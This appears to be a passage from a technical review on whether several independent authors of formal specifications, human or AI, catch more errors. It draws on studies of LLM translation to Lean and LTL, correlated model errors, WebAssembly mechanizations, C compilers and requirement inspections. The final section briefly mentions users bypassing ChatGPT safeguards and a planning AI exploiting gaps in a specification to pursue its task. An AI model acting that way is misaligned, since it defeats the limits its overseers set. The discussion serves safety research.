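Zhang and colleagues measure agreement between judges rather than between translations. A system writes one Lean translation of each of 227 university-level mathematical statements. Two models from different companies, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, grade each translation, and both must give it at least nine out of ten for it to be accepted. The team's own system, an agent that could search and use Lean's error messages, produced valid Lean for 87 percent of the statements, but the judges accepted only 58 percent. An expert agreed with 67 of 70 acceptances. Three other reviewers found that 13 of the 67 translations that the judges rejected were faithful.

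| Method | Task and models | Accepted | Wrong among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| An and colleagues | Chatbot answers against policies, three models | 11% of all answers | 6% |
| Acar and Goldweber, if unanimous | Cloud rules, Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | not measured |
| Wang and colleagues, STL | Instructions, GPT-5.2 | 35% | up to 29% |
| Wang and colleagues, SpaTiaL | Instructions, fine-tuned LLaMA | 89% | up to 11% |
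| Zhang and colleagues | Mathematics, GPT-5.2 agent with two judges | 58% | about 4% |

The tasks differ in difficulty, so the rows aren't a ranking. A third of the answers in Amazon's test were wrong to begin with and should have been refused.

### How often models give the same wrong answer

The largest measurements come from multiple-choice questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same option when both are wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, the average was 60 percent, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Among 349 models on another, it was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent at random. Most questions on the second leaderboard had ten options, so the models had many wrong answers to choose from.

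Kim and colleagues found that models shared more errors when they came from the same company, had the same architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers controlled for these factors. Choosing two accurate models from different companies therefore gives less protection against shared errors than one might expect.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar result with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two good models agree often simply because both are right. The measure, called CAPA, is

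(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For example, two models that each answer 80 percent of four-option questions correctly would agree on about 65 percent by chance. If they agree on 75 percent, CAPA is 0.28. The full version also uses the probability that each model assigns to each option. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those in the same band from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy, and harder questions did not seem to explain much of the rise. Models acting as judges also gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy.

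Both studies predate the current generation of models, and models are more likely to make the same mistake when choosing among fixed options than when writing a formula. Newcomb and Ochoa's results are newer and concern LTL itself. The reported success rates imply that 114 of the 450 formulas were wrong, and 47 of those came from two of the 15 requirements. If one formula is wrong, a second one for the same requirement, picked at random from all six models, is also wrong about half the time, compared with a quarter for formulas in general. The difference arises because some requirements are harder than others, as Eckhardt and Lee described for programs, where some inputs are harder than others.

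The worst requirement allowed a manual override except under two special conditions. Models kept writing something like

`G((automatic and not condition1 and not condition2) implies X override_allowed)`

This correctly permits the override in normal operation, but it doesn't restrict the override under either special condition, because the first part of the implication is then false. The published rates imply that one model got this requirement right four times out of five, another one time out of five, and the other four never, so a vote among the six would give the wrong answer. But if someone took one translation from each model, at least one would be right 84 percent of the time. Examining disagreements therefore works better than voting, for the same reason as it did with human authors.

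The second requirement was that only the person who started a call could talk and everyone else could only listen. Models tended to formalize one half and omit the other. Since they didn't all omit the same half, comparing their formalizations would expose some of these mistakes.

Using a second model as a judge raises the same problem. In Zhang and colleagues' study, Gemini accepted all but 17 of 1,326 translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, so the second judge removed very few. The overlap doesn't measure shared error, because most of those translations were probably right. Zhang and colleagues write that the agreement "is not independent confirmation".

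As translators improve, a disagreement is less likely to mean a translation error. When GPT-5.2 graded translations by two later models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, a review attributed only 4 of its 54 rejections to real translation errors and most of the others to GPT-5.2's own mistakes. The reviewers were also AI models, including Claude Opus 5.5 itself, so they may have been lenient. Still, a project that pairs a strong author with an older checker should expect many false alarms.

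### Paraphrases and translation back into English

A project could also reword the requirement before each translation, which might help if a particular phrase causes the misreading. For example, "whenever anyone is in the zone" suggests a G more strongly than "when a person enters". But whoever writes the paraphrase has to interpret the sentence first, and a model that misinterprets it will repeat the error in every version.

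The evidence for varying the wording is discouraging, though indirect. In *Semantic Abstraction for Natural Language Inference* (2026), models judged whether one sentence follows from another. A majority vote over differently prompted runs did about as well as the baseline or worse. Nogueira and colleagues found that changing the prompt hardly affected shared failures in programs. Neither study reworded requirements for translation into logic.

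Translating the formula back into English gives some separate evidence. Wang and colleagues measured how often each score ranked a wrong STL translation as more doubtful than a right one, where guessing would give 50 percent. Agreement among five translations did so 65.5 percent of the time, back-translation 63.4 percent, and the two together 70.6 percent. Averaging three ways of using a model to judge the meaning gave only 65.6 percent. Among the unanimous translations, where agreement is no help, the back-translation score reached 60 percent, which is better than guessing but far from reliable.

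The robot arm example shows its weakness. A model would probably translate `stop U clear` as "the arm stops until the zone is clear", almost exactly what the safety engineer wrote. The comparison succeeds because both translations rely on the ambiguous word "until", so nobody learns that the formula forbids an endless visit.

Hiding the original from the back-translator doesn't solve this. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) provides only the formal rule and a clause number, so the back-translator can't copy the client's wording, but it can still arrive at the same "until". *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) found that models could explain access policies consistently but fail to reconstruct equivalent ones, evidently because their explanations left out details that mattered. Describing a trace that the formula allows or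 forbids would be a better test, since "someone stays all day and the arm never moves" is hard to interpret in more than one way.

### A person and a model, or two models

People may make more varied mistakes than models do. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Wenger and Kenett in which models' answers to creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's answers did. Some of Almeida and colleagues' pairs of one human and one AI program also failed together less often than pairs of two human programs or two AI programs. But creative tasks and short programs are very different from requirements, and models learned English from people. If writing in English makes authors more likely to leave out a G, as Gordon argues, a person and a model could both leave it out.

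In a small test in Amazon's work, a person spent several hours correcting the rules that the service had derived from an airline's refund policy. On 62 test questions, the uncorrected rules led to 13 approvals, two of them wrong. The corrected rules led to 20 approvals, all correct. The corrections raised both precision and coverage, which stricter agreement among models had not done. However, the person had used some of the test questions while making corrections. The person also reviewed the model's rules instead of writing a separate set, so the result supports careful review more directly than it supports adding a second author.

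The person helped most by resolving ambiguities in the policy. For example, it offered a refund after a five-hour delay without saying whether passengers who travelled anyway could claim it. More translations of that sentence might have revealed the ambiguity, but could not have resolved it.

In *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025), a model builds the formula one piece at a time and keeps every option that it can't rule out with enough confidence. If more than one remains, a second model tries, and the user chooses only if the two models together can't narrow the options to one. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026), a person reviews the rules that automatic checks flag. Both methods save effort, but the user never sees a misreading that the models confidently share.

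A fixed grammar can also serve as the second author. *FOL-Proof* (2026) uses one to derive the possible readings of a sentence, and accepts a model's formula only if a solver proves it equivalent to one of them. The model's training data doesn't shape the grammar, so the two methods are really different. The checker abstains on constructions the grammar doesn't cover, and it would accept either reading of an ambiguous sentence, including the one the client didn't mean.

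None of these studies compares the pairs directly. An experimenter could do so by giving models the sentences about coloured lights from the surveys by Greenman and colleagues, for which human answers are already public, and counting how often two wrong formulas are equivalent within each kind of pair. The experiment would test only how authors translate a finished sentence. A person who has worked beside the robot arm knows about the cleaner with the broom, but if the sentence leaves the cleaner out, collecting more translations will not add that information.

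## What independent formal versions of industry standards have revealed

Many teams have already worked independently from the same standard. Dozens, for example, have written compilers from the public definition of the C language. Researchers have also mechanized several standards, rewriting them in a form that a proof assistant can check or an interpreter can run. If two versions differ on what a program should do, the committee that maintains the standard can decide which is right.

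A researcher may discover a mistake in a standard while formalizing the text, or when a proof fails, a test fails, or two formal versions behave differently. Only a difference between versions is direct evidence that having several authors helps, because the other three can happen with a single formal version.

### Errors that a failed proof exposed

WebAssembly, or Wasm, is a low-level language that runs in all major browsers. Its working group includes Google, Microsoft, Apple and Mozilla. The standard uses both English and formal rules to describe how programs behave, and the group claimed that these rules make the language "type sound". This means that a program that passes the type checker never gets stuck. At every point it has finished, has stopped with a recognized error called a trap, or can take another step.

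Nobody had proved this claim when Watt (2018), in *Mechanising and Verifying the WebAssembly Specification*, translated the rules into the proof assistant Isabelle. The translation takes up about 700 of the project's 11,000 lines. Watt kept it so close to the original that a reader can compare the two line by line. The proof and the modelling work exposed several errors in the draft, and Watt describes the three most significant:

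- A trap, such as the one caused by dividing by zero, should end the whole program. Under the draft's rules, a program could get stuck before the trap reached the outermost level. Watt discovered this while trying to prove soundness.
- The type checker accepted a "return" instruction outside any function, although the designers meant to forbid it. Watt found this during the work on the proof and then modelled several possible corrections for the working group.
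- Wasm programs can call functions that belong to the browser. The draft limited what these functions may do, but one that respected every limit could still crash a well-typed program. Watt found this when extending the model to cover such functions, and the group rewrote that part of the standard.

The first draft was already part of an accepted research paper, but its soundness claim had a "trivial counterexample", according to Watt's slides, *Mechanising WebAssembly*.

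None of these discoveries came from comparing two authors' versions, but the soundness theorem served as a second description of the language. The rules detail each step, while the theorem is a short statement of what must never happen, so a mistake in the rules was unlikely to have a matching mistake in the theorem, even though the same group wrote both. The theorem could also expose rules that were too lax, such as the one for "return", which ordinary verification against those rules would have missed. However, it can't expose every mistake. It would miss a subtraction rule that added the numbers, because programs would give wrong answers but never get stuck.

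Watt also compared versions by using Csmith to generate random C programs, compiling them to Wasm, and running them on both the verified interpreter and several commercial engines. The comparison found no errors in the interpreter or the engines, only a crash in the compilation tool. By then the working group had corrected the rules. Programs compiled from C are also a poor test of unusual cases, since a C compiler is unlikely to put a "return" outside a function.

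### What the second mechanization added

Three years later there were two mechanizations, one in Isabelle and one in another proof assistant, Coq (since renamed Rocq). *Two Mechanisations of WebAssembly 1.0* (Watt, Rao and colleagues) describes the Coq version as closely following the structure of the Isabelle one. The Coq version added executable definitions of arithmetic and of the binary format in which Wasm programs are sent over the internet, while the Isabelle project still relied on unverified programs for both.

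The paper doesn't report finding any error in the standard by comparing the two versions. This isn't surprising, because the first Coq definitions were largely a port of Watt's, so the versions weren't fully independent even though they used different proof assistants. If Watt had misread a rule, the misreading could have passed into Coq.

The paper compares two descriptions of one step, called instantiation, which loads a program and sets up its memory and variables. The standard's definition of this step is circular, because the state after loading depends on the starting values of some variables, and the rule for working out those values refers to the state after loading. The circularity is deliberate, and an explanatory note leaves it to implementers to resolve. The Isabelle project wrote down the circular definition, wrote a separate procedure that a computer can run, and proved the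 two equivalent. This protects against mistakes in the procedure, but the proof would not catch a misreading of the standard that both descriptions share.

### Five mistakes in Wasm 2.0

A misreading of this kind occurred when Xiaojia Rao extended the Coq version to Wasm 2.0. The instruction `br_table` jumps to one of several places in a program. In Wasm 1.0, all of these places had to expect the same types of values. Wasm 2.0 relaxed this requirement, but Rao's typing rule and type checker both still enforced it, so the proof that the checker followed the rule succeeded despite the error. In *Designing and Maintaining an Efficient WebAssembly Mechanisation*, Rao (2025) explains that such "self-consistent" errors are likely when the same people write both the rule and the checker.

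The official test suite exposed the mistake, along with a second misreading in the type system and a place where Rao's software read two numbers in the wrong order because the binary format reverses them. These errors were in the mechanization rather than the standard, but they are modest evidence that a second author is useful, because the tests reflected other people's understanding of the text.

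Rao also found five mistakes in the Wasm 2.0 standard itself:

| Mistake | Effect |
|---|---|
| A new rule merged two older typing rules incorrectly | The rule rejected some valid programs, including certain empty blocks |
| A rule for filling function tables at start-up omitted a step | Every such entry counted as invalid |
| A list of functions that may leave a module did not reach all the typing rules | Some rules were too strict |
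| A definition assumed that a memory's type never changes | The definition conflicted with the instruction that enlarges a memory |
| A rule about the types of values was missing | Other definitions relied on the missing rule |

Rao attributes these discoveries to extending the mechanization, which included formalizing the new text and repairing the proofs. The memory mistake, for instance, undermined a fact that the old soundness proof had relied on. At least three of the five mistakes made the standard too strict, and such mistakes tend to get noticed.

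An outside contributor to the standard found the start-up mistake at about the same time as Rao. When two people search independently, the overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate of the total number of mistakes. If one finds *a* mistakes, the other finds *b*, and *m* are the same, there are probably about *ab*/*m* altogether. Rao found five mistakes, one of which the contributor also found, so the estimate is 5*b*, but Rao doesn't report the contributor's total, *b*. The formula also assumes that all mistakes are equally easy to find. A mistake that makes every entry invalid is easier to find than most, and easy mistakes inflate the overlap, so the real total is probably higher than the formula suggests.

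### From several handwritten versions to one source

The Wasm standard now depends less on separate handwritten versions. Its editors used to write the formal rules first and then translate them into English by hand, and researchers translated the rules by hand again for proof assistants. In March 2025, the Wasm Community Group voted to adopt SpecTec, a language and set of tools that produce all of these versions from one source. In *SpecTec has been adopted*, Rossberg (2025) explains that an author writes the rules in plain text and the software generates the typeset formulas, English prose and Rocq definitions. In September, Rossberg (2025) announced Wasm 3.0, the first version of the standard produced this way.

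SpecTec can also run the generated prose as a program, and it passes all the applicable tests in the official suite. While developing the tool, its creators found what Rossberg calls "numerous bugs" in the old handwritten prose, without giving a count. So the English and the formulas, both official, had disagreed in places without anyone noticing, which shows that a second version helps catch errors only if someone compares it with the first.

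Generating everything from one source prevents copying errors, but it also removes a chance to notice mistakes in the source. If an author writes the wrong rule, the formulas, the prose and the Rocq definitions will all contain it. The developers also plan to generate tests from the same source. Those tests could expose mistakes in a browser, but if the source rule were wrong, a browser that implemented the right rule would fail them. The soundness proof and the older handwritten tests are still separate checks. In March 2025, the automatic proof work covered only Wasm 1.0, and people still wrote the sections on numeric operations and the text format by hand.

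### JavaScript, C and mobile networks

Wasm is easy to mechanize because its standard is compact and already contains formal rules, whereas anyone who mechanizes JavaScript has to start from English prose. Watt got the idea of matching the standard's text line by line from JSCert, a Coq version of a large part of JavaScript. C has several formal versions, including Cerberus and one written in the K framework, a system for defining languages through rewriting rules.

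These versions required their authors to interpret prose, so comparing them could reveal more than comparing the two Wasm mechanizations. But Rao notes that mechanizations usually cover only the core of a language, because the full definition is too large or ambiguous. CompCert's version of C, for example, simplifies some details of how memory works. Two formal versions of C could therefore disagree because of a simplification, even if neither author misread the standard. Watt also cites research by Mark Batty and others that found fundamental deficiencies in many languages' memory models for concurrent programs, including that of C++11. These models are supposed to define what parallel parts of a program may read from shared memory.

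*Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* (2026) uses AI models to find points that the specifications of six protocols leave open. The researchers then tested these points on two independently built mobile network programs, OAI and srsRAN. The programs behaved differently in 60 cases, with at least one in each of the six protocols.

The specification has no rule for a message about a data session that is no longer active. Another gap involves a message that pairs a phone's identifier with the wrong partner identifier, which a delay or deliberate forgery could cause. As with the robot arm's failed sensor, comparing programs can expose an omission that two formal specifications might share.

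The AI models found these gaps and predicted their consequences from the text alone, and comparing the programs confirmed that the gaps mattered. The models' worst-case prediction exactly matched what happened in 63 percent of the confirmed cases, so running the programs added information that reading had not. The count of 60 excludes gaps that the models missed or that both programs happened to fill in the same way.

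### Five versions of a drawing program

*Jas* (Hickey, 2026) shows how several versions of a program can handle the same gap in a specification differently. It describes a drawing application that one developer built five times with AI coding tools, in roughly 120 to 160 evening hours. Four are native programs in Rust, Swift, OCaml and Python, and the fifth is a less complete version for web browsers. All five read the same 23,000-line specification, which describes the application's panels, tools and menus in a form that software can interpret.

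Hickey tested each version by hand and looked for differences. In the panel for choosing colours, this exposed five places where the specification needed to be clearer:

| Situation | What the versions did | What Hickey decided |
|---|---|---|
| The user reduces a colour's saturation to zero | Two reset the hue and two kept it | Keep the hue |
| The user raises black ink to 100 percent | Three reset the other inks and one kept them | Keep the other inks |
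| The user drags a slider limited to certain values | Two rounded only the displayed value, while one rounded during the drag and made the display jump | Round the value when saving it, and show the rounded value |
| The user types a colour code and presses OK | Three applied the code and one restored the old colour | Apply the code |
| The user drags through many shades | Two added every shade to the list of recent colours | Add only the final choice |

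Because of the first gap, two versions returned red when someone working in green dragged the saturation to zero and back. They followed the usual conversion formula literally, and a grey has no hue to preserve. For the same reason, three of the four native versions discarded the other inks. A majority vote among these four would therefore have chosen the wrong behaviour for black ink, and would clearly have chosen the right one only for the typed colour code. Hickey could do better because the developer was also the client and could decide what each version should have done.

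Hickey writes that most gaps appear when a second version is added, and recommends three versions as a good compromise. The table supports the recommendation more than the first claim. Two native versions picked at random would have differed over the hue two times in three, and over the inks half the time. Any three would have exposed the hue problem, and three picked at random would have exposed the ink problem three times in four. These figures overstate how much comparison catches, because a gap that every version filled in the same way would not appear in the table.

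The versions were also far from independent. They shared a specification and used versions of the same interpreter, and Hickey worked on all of them with the same family of AI models. New features usually passed from one version to the next in a fixed order. When the specification was unclear, the AI tended to choose an interpretation confidently without mentioning the ambiguity. Hickey acknowledges that the versions share assumptions from the models' training, but argues that the different screen and graphics systems made the programs more diverse.

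Two engineers discussed the project on a system safety mailing list. In *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, Jones (2026) remarked that the question of correctness had moved from the code to the specification. Martyn (2026) replied that several AI models might share weaknesses, much as people with similar teaching do, and wanted more research before anyone relied on the method for safety. Hickey's results support both points. The comparison improved the specification, but three of the four native programs made the same mistake about something as simple as black ink.

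### C compilers that failed differently

Much older work on C compilers gives a more hopeful result. The group that built Csmith spent nearly three years generating random C programs, compiling each with several compilers and comparing what the compiled programs did. The group reported about 300 bugs but never saw two independently written compilers produce the same wrong result for a test program. Its leader had half expected such cases, because many compiler writers learn from the same textbooks and might copy a flawed description of an algorithm.

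In the launch interceptor experiment, by contrast, about half of the 45 faults appeared in two or more programs. This may be partly because a fault has more chances to recur among 27 programs than among a handful of compilers. But the number of versions is unlikely to fully explain why the compilers had no faults in common.

A better explanation is that most of the bugs were deep inside the optimizer, the part of a compiler that rewrites a program to make it faster. Every compiler has its own internal representation of the program, so its developers face problems that other teams don't have and that have little to do with the C standard. The interceptor programs were much simpler, and most of their difficulty came from the specified task, which was the same for everyone.

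The age of the compilers probably matters too. Ordinary testing may leave shared mistakes behind, as Knight and Leveson suspected, but programmers also regularly move code from one compiler to another and complain when it behaves differently. Over the years this should remove many misreadings of the standard, even those that several compilers share, as long as at least one compiler implements that part correctly. The remaining bugs would then mostly be in the optimizers, where new and complicated code keeps introducing faults.

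In one case, it is hard to say whether C compilers shared an error. On one reading of the 1999 C standard, dividing the smallest possible integer by −1 leaves a well-defined remainder of zero. Most compilers treated the remainder as undefined, partly because the quotient is too large to store. A comparison with the 1999 text might have counted this as a widespread error, but the committee made the remainder undefined in the next edition.

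The Csmith researchers did not test some rarely used features, such as the different ways of rounding decimal numbers. In earlier work on `volatile`, a keyword that tells the compiler not to optimize away certain memory accesses, they found that every compiler they tested sometimes handled it incorrectly. They did not check whether the compilers failed on the same programs. Shared mistakes may well be more common in such neglected features.

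A new version can also work well on ordinary inputs without being mature. Jones mentions an AI-written C compiler that handled correct programs very well but incorrect ones very badly, and notes that correct programs make up most of the training data. Other AI-written compilers could have the same weakness, since their training data would be similar.

The good record of C compilers is therefore only limited encouragement for someone who wants two specifications of a robot arm. A formal specification has no optimizer, and nearly all of it concerns the requirement itself, where separate authors are most likely to make the same mistake. The arm's specification also lacks a compiler's thousands of users, who try it on different problems and report every surprise. In that respect it is closer to the first draft of Wasm, with its "return" outside any function.

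## Several specifications or one reviewed with care

A robot arm doesn't have thousands of users, as a compiler does, to find mistakes in its specification, so its owner has to pay people to look for them. If the budget covers 30 days of skilled work, the project could hire three authors for ten days each and compare their specifications, or spend all 30 days writing and reviewing one. It could also choose reviewers who search that one specification in different ways, such as reading the formulas line by line and simulating a day at the factory.

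Most experiments with N-version programming don't answer this question, because they compare three programs with a single program that cost a third as much.

### When three versions are better than one

Bishop's formula for a majority vote also shows when three versions are worth having. If each version is fault-free with probability p, separately from the others, at least two of the three are fault-free with probability

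p²(3 − 2p)

A single version is faulty with probability 1 − p, so having three reduces the risk by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p)(1 + 2p))

| p | One version faulty | Majority of three faulty | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 70% | 78% | none, the risk rises |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | none |
| 0.9 | 10% | 2.8% | 3.6 times |
| 0.99 | 1% | 0.03% | 34 times |

Redundancy helps most when each version is already good, because a group of three will then seldom contain two faulty versions. When most versions are faulty, a group of three will usually contain at least two faulty ones. Only six of Knight and Leveson's 27 programs never failed, so a single program had a 22 percent chance of being fault-free, and a group of three had only a 13 percent chance of having a fault-free majority. In Lyu and He's flight-control project, 11 of the 12 programs were fault-free after the second acceptance test,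 so the same calculation gives 92 percent for a single program and 98 percent for a group of three.

Skipping verification testing lowers p, which reduces the benefit of having three versions. This counts against an early suggestion by Avizienis, quoted by Knight and Leveson, that combining versions without such testing might reduce costs and increase reliability.

The formula overstates the risk in one way, because two faulty versions don't always fail on the same inputs. But it also understates the risk by assuming that faults in different versions are independent. Suppose each author has a 1 percent chance of getting a requirement wrong, and half of this risk comes from a misleading remark the client made to all of them. A vote among three authors is then wrong about 0.51 percent of the time, which is about half the risk with a single author. If their mistakes were independent, the vote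 would reduce the risk by a factor of 34. If the authors became so careful that they made no mistakes except the shared one, the vote would be no better than a single author. Greater care makes redundancy more valuable only if it also removes the mistakes that authors share.

### The whole budget for one version

Bishop acknowledges that this comparison leaves out the money saved by writing one version instead of three. The project could spend that money on testing and analysing the single version.

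Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, concluded that several versions were still the better choice because they were more reliable than even a state-of-the-art single version, and cost-effective in the long run, especially where failure is expensive. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, set out the reasoning before criticizing it. Voting among versions of ordinary quality reduces failures by some factor, even though the failures are correlated. Hatton judged this factor larger than the improvement from spending the same effort on one state-of-the-art version. Hatton also expected the factor to grow as the versions improved, which would make diversity more attractive at higher reliability targets.

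Littlewood and colleagues tested this last premise on data from two experiments. They imitated a better development process by removing the worst of Knight and Leveson's programs. With all 27 programs, a vote of three was 19 times better than a single program. Removing the four worst lowered this ratio to 7, but removing the 15 worst raised it to 92. The trend supports Hatton. However, six of the 12 remaining programs never failed, so half of all groups of three contained at most one faulty program and could not fail. The ratio of 92 therefore depends on very few faults.

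The NASA sensor programs showed the opposite trend. Littlewood and colleagues compared six operating conditions that differed in the state of the sensors. Voting cut the failure rate by a factor of about 2 in the condition where single programs failed 38 times in a million, and by a factor of 64 where they failed 6,387 times in a million. But these conditions changed the inputs, not the programmers' care, so they don't show what a better process would do. Littlewood and colleagues admit that neither experiment was designed for this question, and conclude that the gain from voting can rise or fall. The coding agents that repeated the launch interceptor experiment are further evidence against Hatton's premise, since their programs failed less often than the students' and gained much less from voting.

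Lui Sha reached the opposite conclusion to Hatton's. According to *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009), Sha (2001) asked whether a team with limited time and money should build one reliable program or three that vote on the result, and almost always favoured the single program.

Whether several specifications are better than one reviewed with care depends on how quickly errors decline with effort. Suppose that doubling the time an author spends on a specification halves the mistakes, which is only a guess but keeps the comparison simple. With the whole budget, one author has a chance e of getting a requirement wrong. If three authors share the budget, each has a chance of 3e. If their mistakes are independent and any two wrong versions outvote a right one, the vote beats the single author only when e is below about 4 percent. With e at 1 percent, the vote is wrong 0.26 percent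 of the time. With e at 10 percent, it is wrong 22 percent of the time.

Two authors and a client who correctly settles every disagreement do better. Each author has a chance of 2e. Let m be the probability that the second author repeats a given mistake of the first. The mistakes that survive then have a probability of 2em, which is less than e if m is below one half. The estimates from the temporal logic surveys put m between 6 and 30 percent, which favours two authors. For the calculation that 15 of the 20 NASA teams left out, m was 74 percent, and one careful author would have been the better choice. (This ignores the cost of the client's time.)

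### How much separate review teams overlap

A project that keeps one specification can still have separate teams review it. In *N-Fold Inspection*, Martin and Tsai describe a method in which N teams inspect the same requirements document without consulting one another, and the project combines their findings. For their pilot study, an expert helped to prepare a 22-page document about a railway traffic control system, and the researchers planted 99 faults in it. Teams of three students had six hours to find them.

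In *An experimental study of fault detection in user requirements documents*, Schneider, Tsai and Martin (1992) repeated the experiment with nine teams. Kantorowitz, Guttman and Arzi report in *The Performance of the N-Fold Requirement Inspection Method* that one team found 35.1 percent of the faults on average, and all nine together found 77.8 percent. If every fault had been equally hard to find, nine separate teams would have found 98 percent. They found fewer because some faults were harder to find than others, just as programs fail together because some inputs are harder to handle than others.

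Kantorowitz and colleagues ran similar experiments with shorter documents. Seven teams checked a two-page description of a costume shop's software and between them found 15 of 18 planted faults, but no fault was found by all seven. The results fitted a simple model, which assumes that 20 percent of faults can't be found by any team of senior students and that a single team's chance of finding each of the others ranges evenly from 90 percent down to zero.

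In the model, the teams' findings also overlap. One team finds 36 percent of the faults, a second adds 14 percentage points, and a ninth adds only one point. If one team has found a fault, another has a 60 percent chance of finding it too. Skill also matters. Seven teams of less experienced students found about 60 percent of the faults, which is what the model predicts for three or four senior teams.

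An industrial experiment gives less reason to add reviewers. In *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) studied 88 inspections by professional developers at Lucent Technologies. They randomly assigned one, two or four reviewers to a team, and one or two teams to each piece of code. Neither the number of reviewers nor the number of teams significantly affected how many defects the inspections found, though some combinations took much longer. Porter and colleagues inspected code, not requirements, and didn't know how many defects remained. Still, their result suggests that gains from student teams with planted faults may not carry over to a working project.

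### Reviewers who use different methods

A second review with the same method mostly finds what the first one found. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, apply Littlewood and Miller's formula for two programming methods to reviews, with faults in place of inputs. Two reviewers can therefore find more faults together than they would if their misses were independent, provided each tends to find what the other misses.

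The data came from a laboratory version of railway signalling work. Researchers took real faults from contractors' sites and planted eight in each of two programs. Twenty-seven students looked for them by reading the code and 36 others by testing. From the share of students who missed each fault, Littlewood and colleagues calculated how many faults two people would leave:

| Two people | Faults left |
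|---|---|
| Both check the code | 24.4% |
| Both test the program | 30.6% |
| One checks and one tests | 18.9% |

Testing was the weaker method, but a checker would still do better with a tester than with another checker. The mixed pair missed slightly less than the 20.6 percent of faults expected if their misses were independent. The reason was a group of faults in the labels that describe permitted train movements. Checkers missed 70 percent of these and testers 29 percent, while checkers missed 33 percent of the other faults and testers 55 percent. A project can measure such differences by planting faults in its own documents, which is much easier than measuring how often separately written programs fail together.

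These were faults in programs, but a more recent experiment found a similar effect with requirements. In *Improving Software Reliability in Nuclear Power Plants via Diversity* (2025), 23 engineering students compared specifications with written statements of what the stakeholders wanted. Nobody had planted the defects. Some students worked through a checklist. Others turned the specification into a model of states and transitions, and a tool ran the model through scenarios for them to examine. The researchers then combined the students' individual results into imaginary teams. For the largest documents, the teams missed these shares of the defects:

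| Method | Two inspectors | Four inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| All use checklists | 53% | 37% |
| All build models | 29% | 14% |
| Half use each method | 25% | 7% |

For a pair, choosing the better method mattered more than mixing methods. For a team of four, mixing methods halved the share that even the model builders missed. But the students had no time limit, so building models may also have taken longer. The same 23 people appear in many of the imaginary teams, which makes the statistical tests look stronger than they are.

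Mixing students of computer science and electrical engineering made no difference. They had all received the same training and documents. The researchers suggest that letting some inspectors question the stakeholders directly might help more. A reviewer who only compares two documents can't discover that the stakeholders' document is wrong.

### What a second author has to decide

Reviewers start from a finished text, which can limit what they think about. In one of Kantorowitz and colleagues' experiments, the instructor forgot to tell students to also look for missing information and functions. The students found so few such faults that the researchers discarded the experiment. The people who failed to notice the missing branches of a fault tree had the same difficulty.

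A reviewer may read `stop U clear` as "stop until clear" and move on, but a second author has no text to approve and has to choose an operator. If they know the difference between U and W, they have to ask whether a visitor may stay for ever. An author with the "weak until" misconception will choose U without asking. The second author may also forget about broken sensors, but if the first author remembered them, comparing the two specifications will show the difference.

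The model builders in the nuclear software experiment were halfway between reviewers and authors, because they had to reconstruct the specification in another form. They found more of the missing requirements than the students with checklists, but checklists worked better for finding incorrect ones. This suggests that constructing something helps people notice gaps. But no experiment covered here compared what a second author and a reviewer found in the same number of hours, so the advantage of writing over reviewing is plausible but unproven.

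A project can get some of the benefit of several specifications with less work. Before opening the specification, the reviewer could write down ten short histories of the arm and mark each as acceptable or not. Software can then check whether the specification accepts and rejects the same histories. The reviewer makes ten fresh decisions without having to write any temporal logic.

### Adjudication, upkeep and false disagreement

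A reviewer who objects to a formula usually has a reason for thinking it wrong, but a distinguishing trace shows only that two specifications differ. Somebody then has to find out which is right. At the error rates of the researchers in the temporal logic survey, somebody would have to do this for about 40 percent of requirements. Some of the differences will be harmless, but reviewers raise false alarms too, and inspection teams normally meet to discard them.

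Several specifications have to be maintained after the first comparison. Suppose the factory decides that the arm may move slowly while a technician adjusts it. Someone has to make the change in every specification and then compare them again. If one engineer edits them all, any misunderstanding of the new rule will end up in all of them. If each author makes the change separately, the client has to explain it several times.

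Programs that vote have to stay in service together, but a project can discard a second specification once it has resolved the differences between the two. It then pays for the extra author only once, but later changes get only an ordinary review. A sensible compromise is to maintain a second version of only those requirements where a mistake could injure someone.

### When another draft costs almost nothing

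AI drafting makes Bishop's comparison fairer, because two more drafts now take little money away from the first. *Reliability via N-version programming* suggests that AI-written code may not need to be as reliable as a compiler's output if vendors keep their models' mistakes uncorrelated. That may be hard, since Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more of their errors.

More drafts also mean more work for the people who judge them. Suppose each draft has a 10 percent chance of misstating a requirement, and the mistakes never match. Two drafts will disagree on 19 percent of the requirements, but ten drafts will disagree on 65 percent. If a specification has 100 requirements and each disagreement takes ten minutes to settle, the work grows from about three hours to nearly eleven. An engineer can dismiss many of these disagreements as slips, but a draft that differs from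 all the others is sometimes the only correct one.

AI also reduces the work in other kinds of review. A model can build a state diagram, propose ways for a sensor to fail or write unusual histories for the owner to judge. The main limit is then the time of people who know what the arm should do. They could spend all of it settling disagreements between drafts, but in an hour with the maintenance crew they might learn about a technician who switches off both the sensor and the gate, which none of the drafts mentions.

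## Author redundancy as a safety argument for AI systems

When all the authors overlook a situation, an ordinary controller encounters it only if it happens to arise, but an AI system that makes its own plans may bring it about if doing so helps with its task. Several proposals would restrict powerful AI systems to the limits of a formal specification, and a mistake in writing that specification could undo the protection.

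### Guaranteed-safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that testing alone can't justify high confidence in an advanced AI system. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, for example, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. They propose to give AI systems a quantitative guarantee, which needs three components:

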